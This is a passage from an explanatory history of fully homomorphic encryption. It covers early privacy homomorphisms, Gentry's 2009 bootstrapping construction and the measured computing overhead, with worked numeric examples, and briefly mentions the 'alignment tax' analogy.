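# Fully homomorphic encryption and the cost that remained after it was proved possible

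## 1978 to 2008: the question is posed and partly answered

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute any function of encrypted data, without the secret key, and get the result in encrypted form. A hospital could send encrypted scans to a cloud company, which could run a diagnostic program on them, and only the hospital could read the diagnosis. Three computer scientists at MIT posed the problem in 1978, and Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, solved it in 2009. In late 2026 the method still takes far more computing than the same work on unencrypted data, and its use is narrow. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, cite such cases because an alignment method could also be provably possible but carry an extra burden (an "alignment tax") that developers refuse to accept.

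Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into a ciphertext, which looks like random digits to anyone without the secret key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a separate, published key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but it normally also prevents computation on the encrypted data. Coron (2017) points out in *A Survey of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that two ciphertexts made with AES, the standard cipher, cannot be used to produce the ciphertext of any combination of the two messages.

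Homomorphic encryption treats a program as a circuit, which is a fixed network of additions and multiplications, or of logic gates, with no branching on the data. A circuit that searches a list always works through the whole list, because stopping at a match would reveal where the match was. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of multiplications in a row on any path through it. Multiplying four numbers takes three multiplications, but (a·b)·(c·d) has depth 2 while ((a·b)·c)·d has depth 3. Depth matters more than the number of operations in much of what follows.

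### What counts as fully homomorphic

An ordinary public-key scheme consists of three algorithms, and a homomorphic scheme adds a fourth, Eval. In the definitions of Gentry (2009), in *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, they work as follows:

- KeyGen takes a security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme is to break, and produces a public key pk and a secret key sk.
- Enc takes pk and a plaintext m and produces a ciphertext c.
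- Eval takes pk, a circuit C and ciphertexts c₁, …, cₜ, and produces a new ciphertext.
- Dec takes sk and a ciphertext and produces a plaintext.

Correctness means that, except with negligible probability, decrypting the output of Eval gives the circuit's output on the plaintexts: Dec(sk, Eval(pk, C, c₁, …, cₜ)) = C(m₁, …, mₜ).

Semantic security, the usual standard of secrecy, is defined by a game. An adversary who holds the public key picks two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than blind guessing, which succeeds half the time. Encryption must therefore be randomised, because if a message always had the same ciphertext, the adversary could encrypt both messages and compare. *Homomorphic Encryption* (Halevi, 2017) uses the same fact to explain how a client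 can ask a server for one of its encrypted files without revealing which. The server computes an encryption of the requested file, but cannot identify the file by comparing the result with the ciphertexts it stores, because each file has many possible ciphertexts and the returned one bears no visible relation to the stored one.

These two conditions still admit a useless scheme, in which Eval only attaches the circuit to the input ciphertexts, and Dec decrypts the inputs and runs the circuit itself. The answer is correct and the server learns nothing, but the client does all the work. Compactness excludes this scheme. It requires the decryption algorithm to be a circuit whose size depends only on the security parameter, not on the circuit the server evaluated, so an answer takes no longer to decrypt after a billion operations than after one. Compactness was the hard part to achieve. Halevi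 notes that non-compact schemes for arbitrary functions go back to the early 1980s, through Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, a technique in which one party sends another a scrambled copy of the whole circuit.

Halevi observes that homomorphic encryption gives no assurance that the server ran the function it was asked to run. NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, a reference page of the US standards institute, lists malleability as an essential feature, meaning that strangers must be able to turn one valid ciphertext into another whose plaintext is related to the original plaintext in a known way. Designers of ordinary encryption often try to prevent this.

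A partially homomorphic scheme supports one operation, addition or multiplication, any number of times. A somewhat homomorphic scheme supports both, but only on a limited class of circuits. A levelled scheme handles every circuit up to a depth that the user fixes when generating the keys, and its public key may grow with that depth. A fully homomorphic scheme handles all circuits under one set of keys. According to *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), most implementations of BGV and BFV, two leading schemes of the 2010s, run only in levelled mode because bootstrapping, the step that would remove the depth limit, is so slow.

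### How to measure the cost

Overhead is a stated measure of an encrypted computation, such as running time, divided by the same measure for that computation on unencrypted data. People quote it most often for latency, the time from request to answer. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption*, timed a small neural network for detecting card fraud on a single processor thread. It took 2.02 seconds on encrypted inputs and 0.52 milliseconds on unencrypted ones, so it ran about 4,000 times slower. The comparison excludes network traffic, the one-time creation and upload of each user's keys, and about half a second of preparation that the server does once per model.

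Amortised throughput measures how much work a machine finishes per second when it processes many inputs together, and it can look far better than latency. *LibFHE* (2026), a software library for graphics processors (GPUs), reports an amortised time, which is the total for a batch divided by the number of ciphertexts in it, and notes that a single ciphertext run alone would take longer. Packing, which stores many values in one ciphertext, widens the gap. In the experiments of *HULK* (2026), one scheme needed a separate ciphertext for every bit, while another fitted up to 32,768 bits into one. Packing that many bits together greatly reduces the time per bit, but it doesn't help someone who has only one bit to process.

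Fully homomorphic encryption also increases memory use. In an example from *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025), an 8 MiB plaintext becomes a 16 MiB ciphertext, but that plaintext is already an encoded polynomial, larger than the numbers it represents. *Rosemary* (2026) counts encoding as well as encryption and puts the memory overhead at between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. The server also needs evaluation keys, which are large public keys, to compute on a user's ciphertexts. These take up more than 5 GiB in the 16 MiB example and about 40 GiB per user in the biggest of Kun's demonstrations.

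Price draws all of this together. A million users with 40 GiB of keys each would need about 43 petabytes of storage. At Kun's figure of $500 for a 20-terabyte drive, that is over a million dollars for drives alone. (Kun's own total is $250,000, but it assumes 512 drives, which would hold only about a quarter of the keys.)

The choice of baseline can change these ratios by orders of magnitude. Kun's recommender model takes 5 minutes on encrypted data with one processor thread and 10 milliseconds on unencrypted data, a 30,000-fold slowdown. Kun's colleagues ran the encrypted version on a single GPU in about 500 milliseconds, which reduced the slowdown to 50-fold. The encryption scheme is as demanding as before, but the encrypted computation has moved to a much more powerful chip while the plain one has stayed on the CPU. A service that also ran its plain model on GPUs, in large batches, would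 see a larger gap. Both ratios are valid for the hardware they compare. A ratio is less useful when the task and machine are not given, as with the cryptographer Nigel Smart's estimate of "maybe 100,000 times slower" in Fortune's *Besides keeping data safe this emerging tech could be a key trust* (2024).

### A loan company's records

*On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) posed the problem with the example of a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, the equivalent of a cloud service today. The service's systems programmers can read anything on the machine, so the company encrypts its records and decrypts them only at its own office. But it also wants to answer questions about the records, such as what the average outstanding loan is, how much income loan payments will bring next month, and how many loans exceed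 $5,000.

The company could buy its own computer, which is expensive. It could fetch the records and process them at its office, which requires a lot of communication. It could persuade the service to add a physically secure set of registers to its processor, where data would be readable only for a moment, an idea close to today's trusted execution environments. Or it could find what Rivest and colleagues called a privacy homomorphism, an encryption function that lets the time-sharing computer work directly on the ciphertexts. They already required that operations on encrypted data be efficient and that an encrypted value not take up much more space than the value itself.

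Rivest and colleagues also concluded that comparisons could not in general be among the permitted operations, even though the company would need them to count its loans over $5,000. Suppose the computer can produce encryptions of constants of its choice and can test whether one encrypted number is less than another. A malicious programmer can then start from an encryption of 1, double it repeatedly until it exceeds the target, and find the exact value by bisection. For a $5,000 loan, this takes about 25 comparisons. Modern FHE prevents this attack because the outcome of a comparison stays encrypted. The server computes a ciphertext of "yes" or "no" but cannot tell which it holds, so it cannot use the result to guide the bisection.

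One of the sample schemes in the 1978 paper was RSA, the public-key system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had just invented. In its textbook form, the ciphertext of m is mᵉ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes and e is public. With N = 5 × 11 = 55 and e = 3, the message 2 becomes 2³ = 8, and the message 7 becomes 7³ = 343, which leaves 13 on division by 55. A server that knows neither message multiplies the ciphertexts to get 8 × 13 = 104, which leaves 49. The key-holder decrypts with the secret exponent 27, and 49²⁷ mod 55 is 14, the product of 2 and 7. This works because (m₁ᵉ)(m₂ᵉ) = (m₁m₂)ᵉ. The multiplication is modulo N, so a product above 54 would wrap around in this example, but real moduli are hundreds of digits long.

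Textbook RSA is still not semantically secure because it uses no randomness. In this toy system, 7 always encrypts to 13. The systems programmer at the time-sharing service can use the public key to build a table of every plausible loan amount and its encryption, then look up the company's encrypted records in it. Practical RSA encryption prevents this by adding random padding, but then multiplying two ciphertexts no longer gives an encryption of the product.

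Brickell and Yacobi (1988), in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, broke the other four sample schemes, two of them from ciphertexts alone. One scheme encrypted x as gˣ modulo n = pq, so that multiplying ciphertexts added the messages. To decrypt, the recipient had to compute logarithms modulo p, which is feasible when p−1 has only small prime factors, but that same property lets a known algorithm factor n. Another scheme treated the binary digits of x as the coefficients of a polynomial and published the polynomial's values at secret points. If a secret point is 10, the number 11 (binary 1011) becomes 1,011, and the cube root of 1,011, rounded down, reveals the secret point.

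An attacker could break the remaining two schemes with a few known plaintexts. One scheme represented a number by its remainders modulo two secret primes. With primes 13 and 17, the number 100 becomes (9, 15) and 150 becomes (7, 14). An attacker who knows both plaintexts computes 100 − 9 = 91 and 150 − 7 = 143, whose greatest common divisor is 13. The same calculation with the second remainders gives 17. The other scheme wrote numbers in a secret base, and the same attack on the final digit broke it.

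Known plaintexts are easy to obtain. In the discussion printed with the 1978 paper, Michael Rabin remarked that a bank depositor knows the amounts going into the account and can follow them through the encrypted system. Rivest agreed that such attacks threatened every scheme in the paper, and he did not consider any of the schemes very satisfactory.

### One operation, then one multiplication

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security in 1982 and, in the same paper, gave the first scheme with a proof of it. The scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The public key is N, a product of two secret primes, and a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r and sends r² mod N; to encrypt a 1, the sender sends r²x mod N. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell a square from a non-square, and the scheme's security assumes that nobody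 else can. With N = 55 and x = 2, the bit 1 becomes 18 if r is 3 and 32 if r is 4. The product of these two ciphertexts modulo 55 is 26, which is a square modulo both 5 and 11 and so decrypts to 0. Multiplying ciphertexts therefore computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the bits, which is addition modulo 2. The ciphertext is much longer than the message because every bit becomes a number as long as N.

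Taher ElGamal's 1985 scheme supports multiplication instead. Each ciphertext is a pair (gʳ, m·hʳ) with a fresh random r, and multiplying two pairs component by component gives an encryption of the product of their messages. Textbook RSA has the same property, but its encryption is not randomized.

Pascal Paillier's 1999 scheme adds encrypted whole numbers. A message m becomes gᵐ·zᴺ mod N² for a random z, and the product of two ciphertexts encrypts m₁ + m₂ modulo N. Coron gives electronic voting as the application. Each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1, anyone can multiply the ballots together, and the authorities decrypt only the total. Paillier's scheme would also have served the loan company for most purposes, because an average and a forecast of income can both be computed from sums. Counting the loans over $5,000 is harder. The company could have stored an encrypted flag with each loan, 1 if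 it exceeded $5,000 and 0 if not, and had the service add up the flags, but only if it had foreseen the question before encrypting.

A scheme that both added and multiplied would remove the need for foresight. On bits, addition modulo 2 is XOR and multiplication is AND. With the constant 1 they yield the remaining logic gates: NOT x is 1 + x, and x OR y is x + y + xy. Any function of a fixed number of bits is a circuit of such gates, so a server that can add and multiply encrypted bits without limit can compute anything, provided that the programmer first unrolls loops and replaces branches. "If b then x, else y" becomes bx + (1 + b)y, which computes both alternatives and keeps one. For two-bit numbers with digits x₁x₀ and y₁y₀, "x is greater than y" becomes

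x₁(1 + y₁) + (1 + x₁ + y₁)·x₀(1 + y₀).

The first term covers the case where the leading digits determine the result, and the rest covers the case where they are tied. The formula has depth 2 and multiplies up to three encrypted digits together. Longer numbers require greater depth and products of more digits.

By the 1990s cryptographers had schemes that could both add and multiply encrypted data, but the ciphertexts grew rapidly. In Polly Cracker, by Michael Fellows and Neal Koblitz, the secret key is a point, and a ciphertext is the message plus a random-looking polynomial that equals zero at that point. Evaluating the ciphertext at the point recovers the message. Sums and products of ciphertexts decrypt correctly for the same reason, but each multiplication can square the number of terms. A polynomial of 100 terms can grow to 10,000 after one level of multiplication and to 100 million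 after two. Gentry notes that attacks had broken various parameter choices, though no efficient general attack was known.

In 1999 Tomas Sander, Adam Young and Moti Yung found a scheme whose ciphertexts grew more slowly, though still exponentially with the depth of the circuit. They built it from an additively homomorphic scheme, and each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the ciphertext by a constant. Beaver (2000) described it as non-interactive computing on encrypted inputs for circuits of logarithmic depth, and it isn't feasible for deeper ones. If the constant were only 2, ten levels would lengthen a ciphertext about a thousandfold, and a hundred levels would lengthen it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

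In 2005 Boneh, Goh and Nissim, in *Evaluating 2-DNF Formulas on Ciphertexts*, stopped the growth, but their scheme allowed only one multiplication. It encrypts a message m as gᵐhʳ, an element of a group G whose order is a product of two secret primes. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages, much as in Paillier's scheme. To multiply messages, the scheme uses a new element, a bilinear map. This is a function e that takes two elements of G to an element of a second group G₁ and satisfies e(uᵃ, vᵇ) = e(u, v)ᵃᵇ, so the exponents multiply instead of adding. Applied to encryptions of m₁ and m₂, the map gives e(g, g) raised to the power m₁m₂, times a random factor that the key-holder can remove. The result can still be added to other ciphertexts in G₁, but it can't be multiplied again because there is no second map that takes elements of G₁ as input.

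The server can thus evaluate any polynomial of total degree two. Boneh and colleagues used this to let an election authority check that an encrypted vote v is valid by computing v(v − 1), which is zero only when v is 0 or 1. They also used it to reduce communication in the basic step of a standard protocol for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. That communication had grown with the square root of the database's size and now grew with the cube root, so for a million entries it was proportional to 100 instead of 1,000. But even comparing two encrypted two-bit numbers takes degree three. Results also have to be small numbers, because decryption ends in a search whose length grows with the square root of the range of possible answers. Boneh and colleagues noted that a map on n elements instead of two would allow polynomials of degree n, and left constructing one as an open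 problem.

In 2007, Yuval Ishai and Anat Paskin took a different approach using branching programs, which are decision diagrams that a computer follows from node to node, reading one bit of the input at a time. In their scheme, the length of the encrypted answer depends on the longest path rather than the number of nodes, so a large diagram can give a short answer if its paths are short, although the server still has to process every node.

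Thirty years of work had produced schemes with unlimited additions, schemes with unlimited multiplications, and schemes that allowed both but only for limited computations. No theorem ruled out something better. The obstacle for Goldwasser–Micali and Paillier was that the message sits in an exponent. Multiplying ciphertexts adds the exponents, and nobody knew an efficient way to multiply two hidden exponents and get back a ciphertext of the same kind. The bilinear map can multiply them once, but its output lies in a different group. Richer algebra also helped attackers. Gentry cites a result of Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton that, under a reasonable number-theoretic assumption, any deterministic scheme that both adds and multiplies modulo n can be broken in less than exponential time. Encryption therefore had to be randomized, and in Polly Cracker the random part of the ciphertext grew with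 each multiplication.

Another family of schemes, built on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and on error-correcting codes, hid each message behind a small random error, now usually called noise. Adding two ciphertexts added their errors. Multiplying them, in the few such schemes that allowed it, made the ciphertexts grow exponentially with depth. Once the error in a ciphertext passed a threshold, decryption returned the wrong message. Decrypting and re-encrypting before that point would reduce the error, but this requires the secret key, which the server must never have.

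## 2009 to 2011: Gentry's construction and its first measured cost

Gentry found a way for the server to reduce the noise without holding the unencrypted key. The server runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. Gentry called this step bootstrapping and published it in 2009, together with a scheme built on lattices. Later that year, he and three colleagues produced a simpler scheme that uses only whole numbers, which makes it easier to see how noise builds up.

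### Noise in a scheme of whole numbers

The secret key in van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

The ciphertext is close to a multiple of p, and the distance between them, m + 2r, is the noise. The noise is odd when the bit m is 1 and even when m is 0, so anyone who knows p can compute the noise and read the bit from its parity.

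If p = 1001, r = 3 and q = 50, the bit 1 encrypts to 50,057, which is 7 more than a multiple of 1001, so its noise is 7. With r = 2 and q = 41, another 1 encrypts to 41,046, with noise 5. The sum of the two ciphertexts has noise 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the sum of 1 and 1 modulo 2. Their product, 2,054,639,622, has noise 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd, so it decrypts correctly to 1.

If the server now squares that product, the noise becomes 35² = 1,225, which is more than p. The remainder after division by 1001 is 224, an even number, so decryption returns 0 when the right answer is 1. Errors begin even earlier, at p/2, because the key-holder measures the distance to the nearest multiple of p, above or below. A noise of 525 would be read as −476 and decrypt to 0 instead of 1. The server cannot detect these errors, because measuring the noise requires p.

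Adding two ciphertexts adds their noises, but multiplying them multiplies the noises, so each further level of multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise. In his 2010 overview, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry suggested a fresh noise of λ bits, a key p of λ² bits and a q of λ⁵ bits, where λ is the security parameter. With these sizes, somewhat fewer than λ ciphertexts can be multiplied together. For λ = 128, a common security level, this allows at most seven levels of multiplication, which Gentry considered enough for a basic keyword search. But a q of 128⁵ bits would make the ciphertext for a single bit about 4 gigabytes long.

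The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to find p. An attacker who had the exact multiples 50,050 and 41,041 could find 1001 in a few steps with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The same algorithm returns 1 for the near-multiples 50,057 and 41,046. Recovering p from near-multiples is the approximate greatest common divisor problem, and van Dijk and colleagues proved that breaking their somewhat homomorphic scheme is at least as hard as solving it. With numbers this small, an attacker could guess the noises. At the sizes Gentry suggests, the known attacks take time roughly exponential in λ.

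So far, only someone who knows p can encrypt. To turn this into a public-key scheme, the key-holder publishes a long list of encryptions of zero, and a sender adds a random selection of them to the bit. If the list includes 7,009 and 13,017, whose noises are 2 and 4, a sender can encrypt the bit 1 by adding both to it, which gives 20,027, with noise 7.

### Decrypting under encryption

The original scheme, from Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009), has the same structure but uses vectors instead of whole numbers. A ciphertext is a point near a lattice point, and the offset encodes the message. Many sets of vectors, or bases, generate the same lattice. The key-holder keeps a basis of short, nearly perpendicular vectors, which makes it easy to find the lattice point nearest to a ciphertext. The public key is a basis of long, skewed vectors, which is good enough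 for encrypting but not for decrypting. In an ideal lattice, each point also corresponds to a polynomial, so the server can multiply ciphertexts as well as add them. The length of the offset roughly squares with each level of multiplication, so the scheme supports only shallow circuits.

Decryption removes noise completely. It takes a secret key and a ciphertext and returns a bit, so a circuit can compute it. Gentry called a scheme bootstrappable if it can evaluate a circuit in which two copies of its own decryption circuit feed into one more gate. That gate can be a NAND, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and any circuit can be rebuilt from NAND gates alone. Gentry proved that any bootstrappable scheme can be used to construct, for any chosen depth d, a scheme that evaluates every circuit of depth d.

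The server knows the ciphertext it wants to refresh and lacks only the key. Decrypting that ciphertext is therefore a function of the key, and the server can evaluate a function of an encrypted key just as it evaluates functions of any other encrypted data:

1. The key-holder generates two key pairs, encrypts every bit of the first secret key, sk₁, under the second public key, pk₂, and gives the results to the server.
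2. The server takes a ciphertext c that encrypts m under the first public key and is noisy but still decryptable. It encrypts each bit of c under pk₂, so m is now inside two layers of encryption.
3. The server evaluates the decryption circuit on the encrypted bits of sk₁ and c. By the correctness of Eval, it obtains an encryption under pk₂ of Dec(sk₁, c), which is m.

Evaluating the decryption circuit removes the inner layer of encryption and its noise. The evaluation creates new noise, but the amount depends on the circuit and on the noise in the freshly encrypted bits, not on how noisy c had become. To also compute a NAND, the server decrypts two ciphertexts this way and applies the gate to the results before the new noise gets too large. It repeats this at the next level of the circuit, with sk₂ encrypted under a third public key, and so on.

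In his thesis, Gentry gives a rule of thumb for how much noise a refresh may leave. If decryption works up to a noise of N, a refreshed ciphertext should have noise below √N, so that the product of two such ciphertexts has noise below N and the server can refresh it again. In the example with p = 1001, N is 500 and √N is about 22. The ciphertexts with noises 7 and 5 were safe to multiply, but their product had noise 35, so the server needed to refresh it before squaring it.

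Gentry explains his construction with the analogy of a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers and has them assemble rings inside locked boxes with built-in gloves. When the gloves stiffen after a minute, the worker puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key. The worker then uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first box and continue assembling the ring. This works only if unlocking a box takes less than a minute, leaving a little time to work on the ring.

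The chain of encrypted keys does not weaken the scheme, because the encrypted key bits are indistinguishable from encryptions of zeros to anyone without the next secret key. Gentry's proof turns any successful attack on the depth-d scheme into an attack on the underlying one. The new attack's success is smaller by a factor of at most ℓ(d + 1), where ℓ is the number of bits that represent a key or ciphertext.

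But the chain needs a new public key for each level, so the key-holder has to fix the depth in advance, and the scheme is only levelled. To remove the limit, the key-holder can encrypt the secret key under the matching public key, and the server can then use that one encrypted key at every level. Semantic security does not guarantee that this is safe, because its definition only covers messages the adversary can choose, and he can't choose a secret key he doesn't know. For example, a scheme that encrypts normally but outputs the message in the clear whenever the message is the secret key could be semantically secure, yet publishing an encryption of its secret key would reveal the key.

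Gentry also needed circular security, meaning that an encryption of the secret key under its own public key reveals nothing. He knew of no attack on his scheme that exploited such an encryption, and remarked that schemes that fail in this way tend to be contrived. He first tried to prove that his scheme had the property, then turned to the chain of keys when the cryptographer Ran Canetti suggested it as a way to avoid needing circular security. The thesis proves circular security for a modified scheme, but only in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as perfectly random. The question remained relevant because bootstrapping had no known alternative. Halevi and Shoup (2020), in *Bootstrapping for HElib*, still called it the only known way to build a scheme whose parameters do not depend on the complexity of the computation.

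### Squashing the decryption circuit

The theorem applies only to bootstrappable schemes, and Gentry's first scheme apparently just missed being one. The whole-number scheme fell short in the same way. Its decryption rule can be written as

m = (last bit of c) XOR (last bit of c/p, rounded to the nearest whole number).

For c = 50,057, the last bit is 1. The quotient 50.007 rounds to 50, whose last bit is 0, so m is 1. The division is the difficult part. The server has to multiply c by 1/p using about as many binary digits as p has, which is λ² in Gentry's setting. Because of the carries in a long multiplication, some digits of the result depend on products of about λ² input bits, but the scheme can only multiply fewer than λ ciphertexts together. A longer p would leave more room for noise, but it would also require more digits of 1/p, making decryption more complex.

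Gentry's solution, which he called squashing, was to do most of the division before decryption. The key-holder publishes a hint, a list of β numbers between 0 and 2. A small secret subset of α numbers from the list adds up to 1/p plus a multiple of 2. Whoever produces a ciphertext multiplies it by every number on the list and attaches the results, keeping only a few binary places of each. The decryption circuit then only has to add the α attached numbers that belong to the secret subset and round the total.

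With p = 1001, the list could be 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 + 1/1001 and 0.3. The secret subset is the first and third numbers, which add up to 2 + 1/1001. The server multiplies each number in the list by 50,057, drops multiples of 2 and keeps one decimal place, which gives 0.8, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.1. The key-holder can then decrypt without dividing by p, by adding the first and third results. The sum is 2.0, which is even, so the last bit of the rounded quotient is 0. The last bit of 50,057 is 1, so the message is again 1.

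The new secret key is a string of β bits marking which numbers are in the subset. Adding α short numbers involves products of only slightly more than α bits, so if α is a little smaller than λ, the scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit plus one more gate. Squashing also reduces the permitted noise from p/2 to p/16, because the attached numbers are imprecise, but Gentry found that this made little difference.

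The hint reveals something about p, so the security proof needs a second assumption, that the sparse subset sum problem is hard. The problem is to find, in a long list of numbers, a small subset that adds up to a given total. Trying every subset is infeasible when α is close to λ. Lattice methods can find the subset if its sum is far closer to the target than any other, so the list must be long enough for exponentially many wrong subsets to come equally close. Gentry sets its length, β, at roughly λ⁵. Cryptographers had studied similar problems in systems where a smartcard hands part of its decryption work to a server, but this assumption was less familiar than the one about the lattice problem. Cheon and Stehlé later built a whole-number scheme that did not need this assumption, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers Revisited*.

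### What the proof said about cost

Gentry's proof of security is conditional, as for practically all public-key encryption. The levelled scheme is secure if the sparse subset sum problem and a problem about nearest points in ideal lattices are both hard, and the version without a depth limit also needs circular security. Commenting on the paper by van Dijk and colleagues, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich described Gentry's result as the first evidence that fully homomorphic encryption is possible. He thought the paper's whole-number scheme strengthened this evidence because it was simpler and relied on a more elementary assumption.

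Gentry proved that the work per gate is at most polynomial in λ, which rules out the exponential growth of the earlier schemes. The theorem does not specify the exponent or the constant factor, so it would hold whether the work per gate was λ² or a million times λ¹⁰.

In his overview, Gentry estimated that evaluating the decryption function takes about λ⁶ steps for the lattice scheme and λ¹⁰ for the whole-number scheme, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With λ = 128, λ⁶ is about 4 trillion and λ¹⁰ is about 10²¹. He attributed these high counts to the need to write the decryption procedure as a circuit, which is somewhat inefficient in itself, and to the large ciphertext that then replaces each bit in that circuit.

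Gentry called λ⁶ high but "not totally unreasonable", since RSA decryption at the same level of security also takes about λ⁶ steps. The comparison favours his scheme, because an RSA user does this work once per message, while a server that bootstraps after every gate does it millions of times in a program of ordinary size. Gentry also pointed out that many processors can share the work of his scheme's decryption function, which is not true of RSA.

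In 2010 Stehlé and Steinfeld, in *Faster Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reduced the computation needed per gate from about λ⁶ to about λ³·⁵. They also showed how to fill gaps in Gentry's proof of the λ⁶ figure. Part of the saving came from assuming a weaker attacker. When Gentry chose parameters for the sparse subset sum problem, he assumed an attacker who could find the very shortest vector in a lattice, although elsewhere he assumed only the best algorithms known, which find approximately shortest vectors. Using the second assumption throughout allowed smaller parameters. The rest came from allowing a negligible chance that decryption fails, which roughly halves the precision the attached numbers need and so simplifies the decryption circuit. With λ = 128, λ³·⁵ is about 24 million, roughly 200,000 times smaller than λ⁶, though the actual saving depends on the constants that both formulas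 omit.

### The first timings

In 2010, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren made the first attempt to implement Gentry's scheme. They used a special kind of lattice that two integers can describe, and got the somewhat homomorphic part working, but not bootstrapping. They estimated that their squashed decryption circuit would multiply a few hundred encrypted bits together, which would require a lattice of about 130 million dimensions, but their program could not generate keys for lattices of more than 2,048 dimensions.

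Gentry and Halevi got the whole construction to run in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. They found a much faster way to generate keys and simplified the squashed decryption procedure until it multiplied at most 15 encrypted bits together. They adopted Stehlé and Steinfeld's tighter analysis of the subset sum problem but not the idea of tolerating decryption errors, because decryption would have failed too often at their parameter sizes.

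They also measured how much multiplication the underlying scheme could handle before noise ruined the result. For polynomials in 64 encrypted bits, the highest degree that always decrypted correctly rose from 13 to 33 when they lengthened the numbers in the secret key from 64 to 128 bits. Changing the lattice's dimension made almost no difference, so they could set the length of those numbers according to how many multiplications bootstrapping needed, then choose the dimension for security alone.

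Gentry and Halevi presented the figures below in a 2010 talk, *A Working Implementation of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. They had planned to use IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, but found that a machine with one 2.83 GHz Xeon processor and 24 GB of memory was enough. The ciphertext sizes follow from the integer lengths they report.

| Setting | Dimension | Ciphertext for one bit | Public key | Key generation | One bootstrapping |
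|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 512 | 25 kB | 17 MB | 2.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Small | 2,048 | 100 kB | 70 MB | 40 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Medium | 8,192 | 400 kB | 285 MB | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Large | 32,768 | 1.6 MB | 2.3 GB | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

The often-quoted range of 30 seconds to 30 minutes starts at the small setting, which was probably not secure. Gentry and Halevi's analysis, which they called "rather crude", suggested that the scheme might be secure in practice at dimension 8,192 or 32,768, so the realistic times were 3 and 30 minutes. They invited other cryptographers to test this by attacking sample keys and ciphertexts. In *Cryptanalytic Challenges for FHE* (2010), presented at a conference that August, Gentry and Halevi said they would post the challenges once they had found a website to host 3 GB of files.

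Each bootstrapping refreshes a single encrypted bit. A program with a million multiplications and a refresh after each would take almost 6 years at the medium setting and 57 years at the large one. An ordinary 2.83 GHz processor can carry out a logical operation in one clock cycle, so a gate at the large setting, which takes half an hour, is about 5 trillion times slower. Bootstrapping takes up nearly all of that time. Encryption and decryption don't require it, and at the large setting encrypting a bit took 5.3 seconds on average in a batch, while decrypting one took 0.6 seconds.

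### Forecasts made before there was a program to time

IBM, where Gentry had spent his summers as an intern, announced the result in June 2009. The announcement, reprinted in Jacob's *IBM Researcher solves longstanding cryptographic Challenge* (2009), referred to "deep and unlimited analysis of encrypted information". IBM also acknowledged that the technology was years away, according to *IBM researcher Craig Gentry discusses breakthrough* (2009), an interview by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

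Gentry told IAPP that no implementation existed yet, only a mathematical description. He expected researchers to make the algorithms much faster within "the next couple of years or so", and thought this would help far more than faster hardware over the same period. Asked when databases could use the method, he said it was "dangerous to speculate". He also pointed out that functions simple enough to run without bootstrapping were much closer to practical use, and guessed that these would include some ordinary database queries. At the end of his jewellery story, the gloves slow production so badly that after a few days the owner reserves the boxes for pieces with the most valuable diamonds and hires a researcher to develop better gloves.

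The security writer Bruce Schneier was much less hopeful. In a July 2009 blog post, *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, he called the discovery "an amazing piece of work" but the scheme "completely impractical". He wrote that IBM's examples, such as filtering spam in encrypted email, might be possible "someday, but not in my lifetime". He cited an article in which Gentry had estimated that a Google search with encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times as much computing as a normal one. He wrote that by Moore's law it would be 40 years before an encrypted search was as efficient as an ordinary one in 2009, and he thought even that was optimistic.

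A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the figure of 40 years assumes that computers double in speed every year. If they doubled every two years, it would be 80. Both figures also assume that the algorithms don't improve, and Schneier believed that the obstacle was inherent in Gentry's method and that clever optimisation would not remove it. One of his reasons was that ciphertexts and decryption times grow enormously with the number of operations. This was mistaken, because Gentry's scheme is compact, so neither depends on the size of the circuit.

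Web search is also an unusually hard case. An ordinary computer needs about 30 comparisons to find an entry in a sorted list of a billion, but an encrypted search has to go through every entry. That alone makes the search some 30 million times longer, and computing on ciphertexts slows it further. As a compromise, Gentry suggested that a user could reveal which 1% of the files matter, which would reduce the server's work by a factor of 100.

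Gentry turned out to be closer than Schneier on the pace of progress. At Eurocrypt 2021, according to *Four Generations of Homomorphic Encryption And An Eight-fold Improvement Each Year* (2021), he put the improvement since his thesis at a factor of eight per year. At that rate, a trillion-fold gap would close in a little over 13 years. But such a rate depends on whether it measures throughput or latency, and Kun's fraud-detection model still had a 4,000-fold latency overhead in 2026.

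## 2011 to 2013: standard assumptions and many values in one ciphertext

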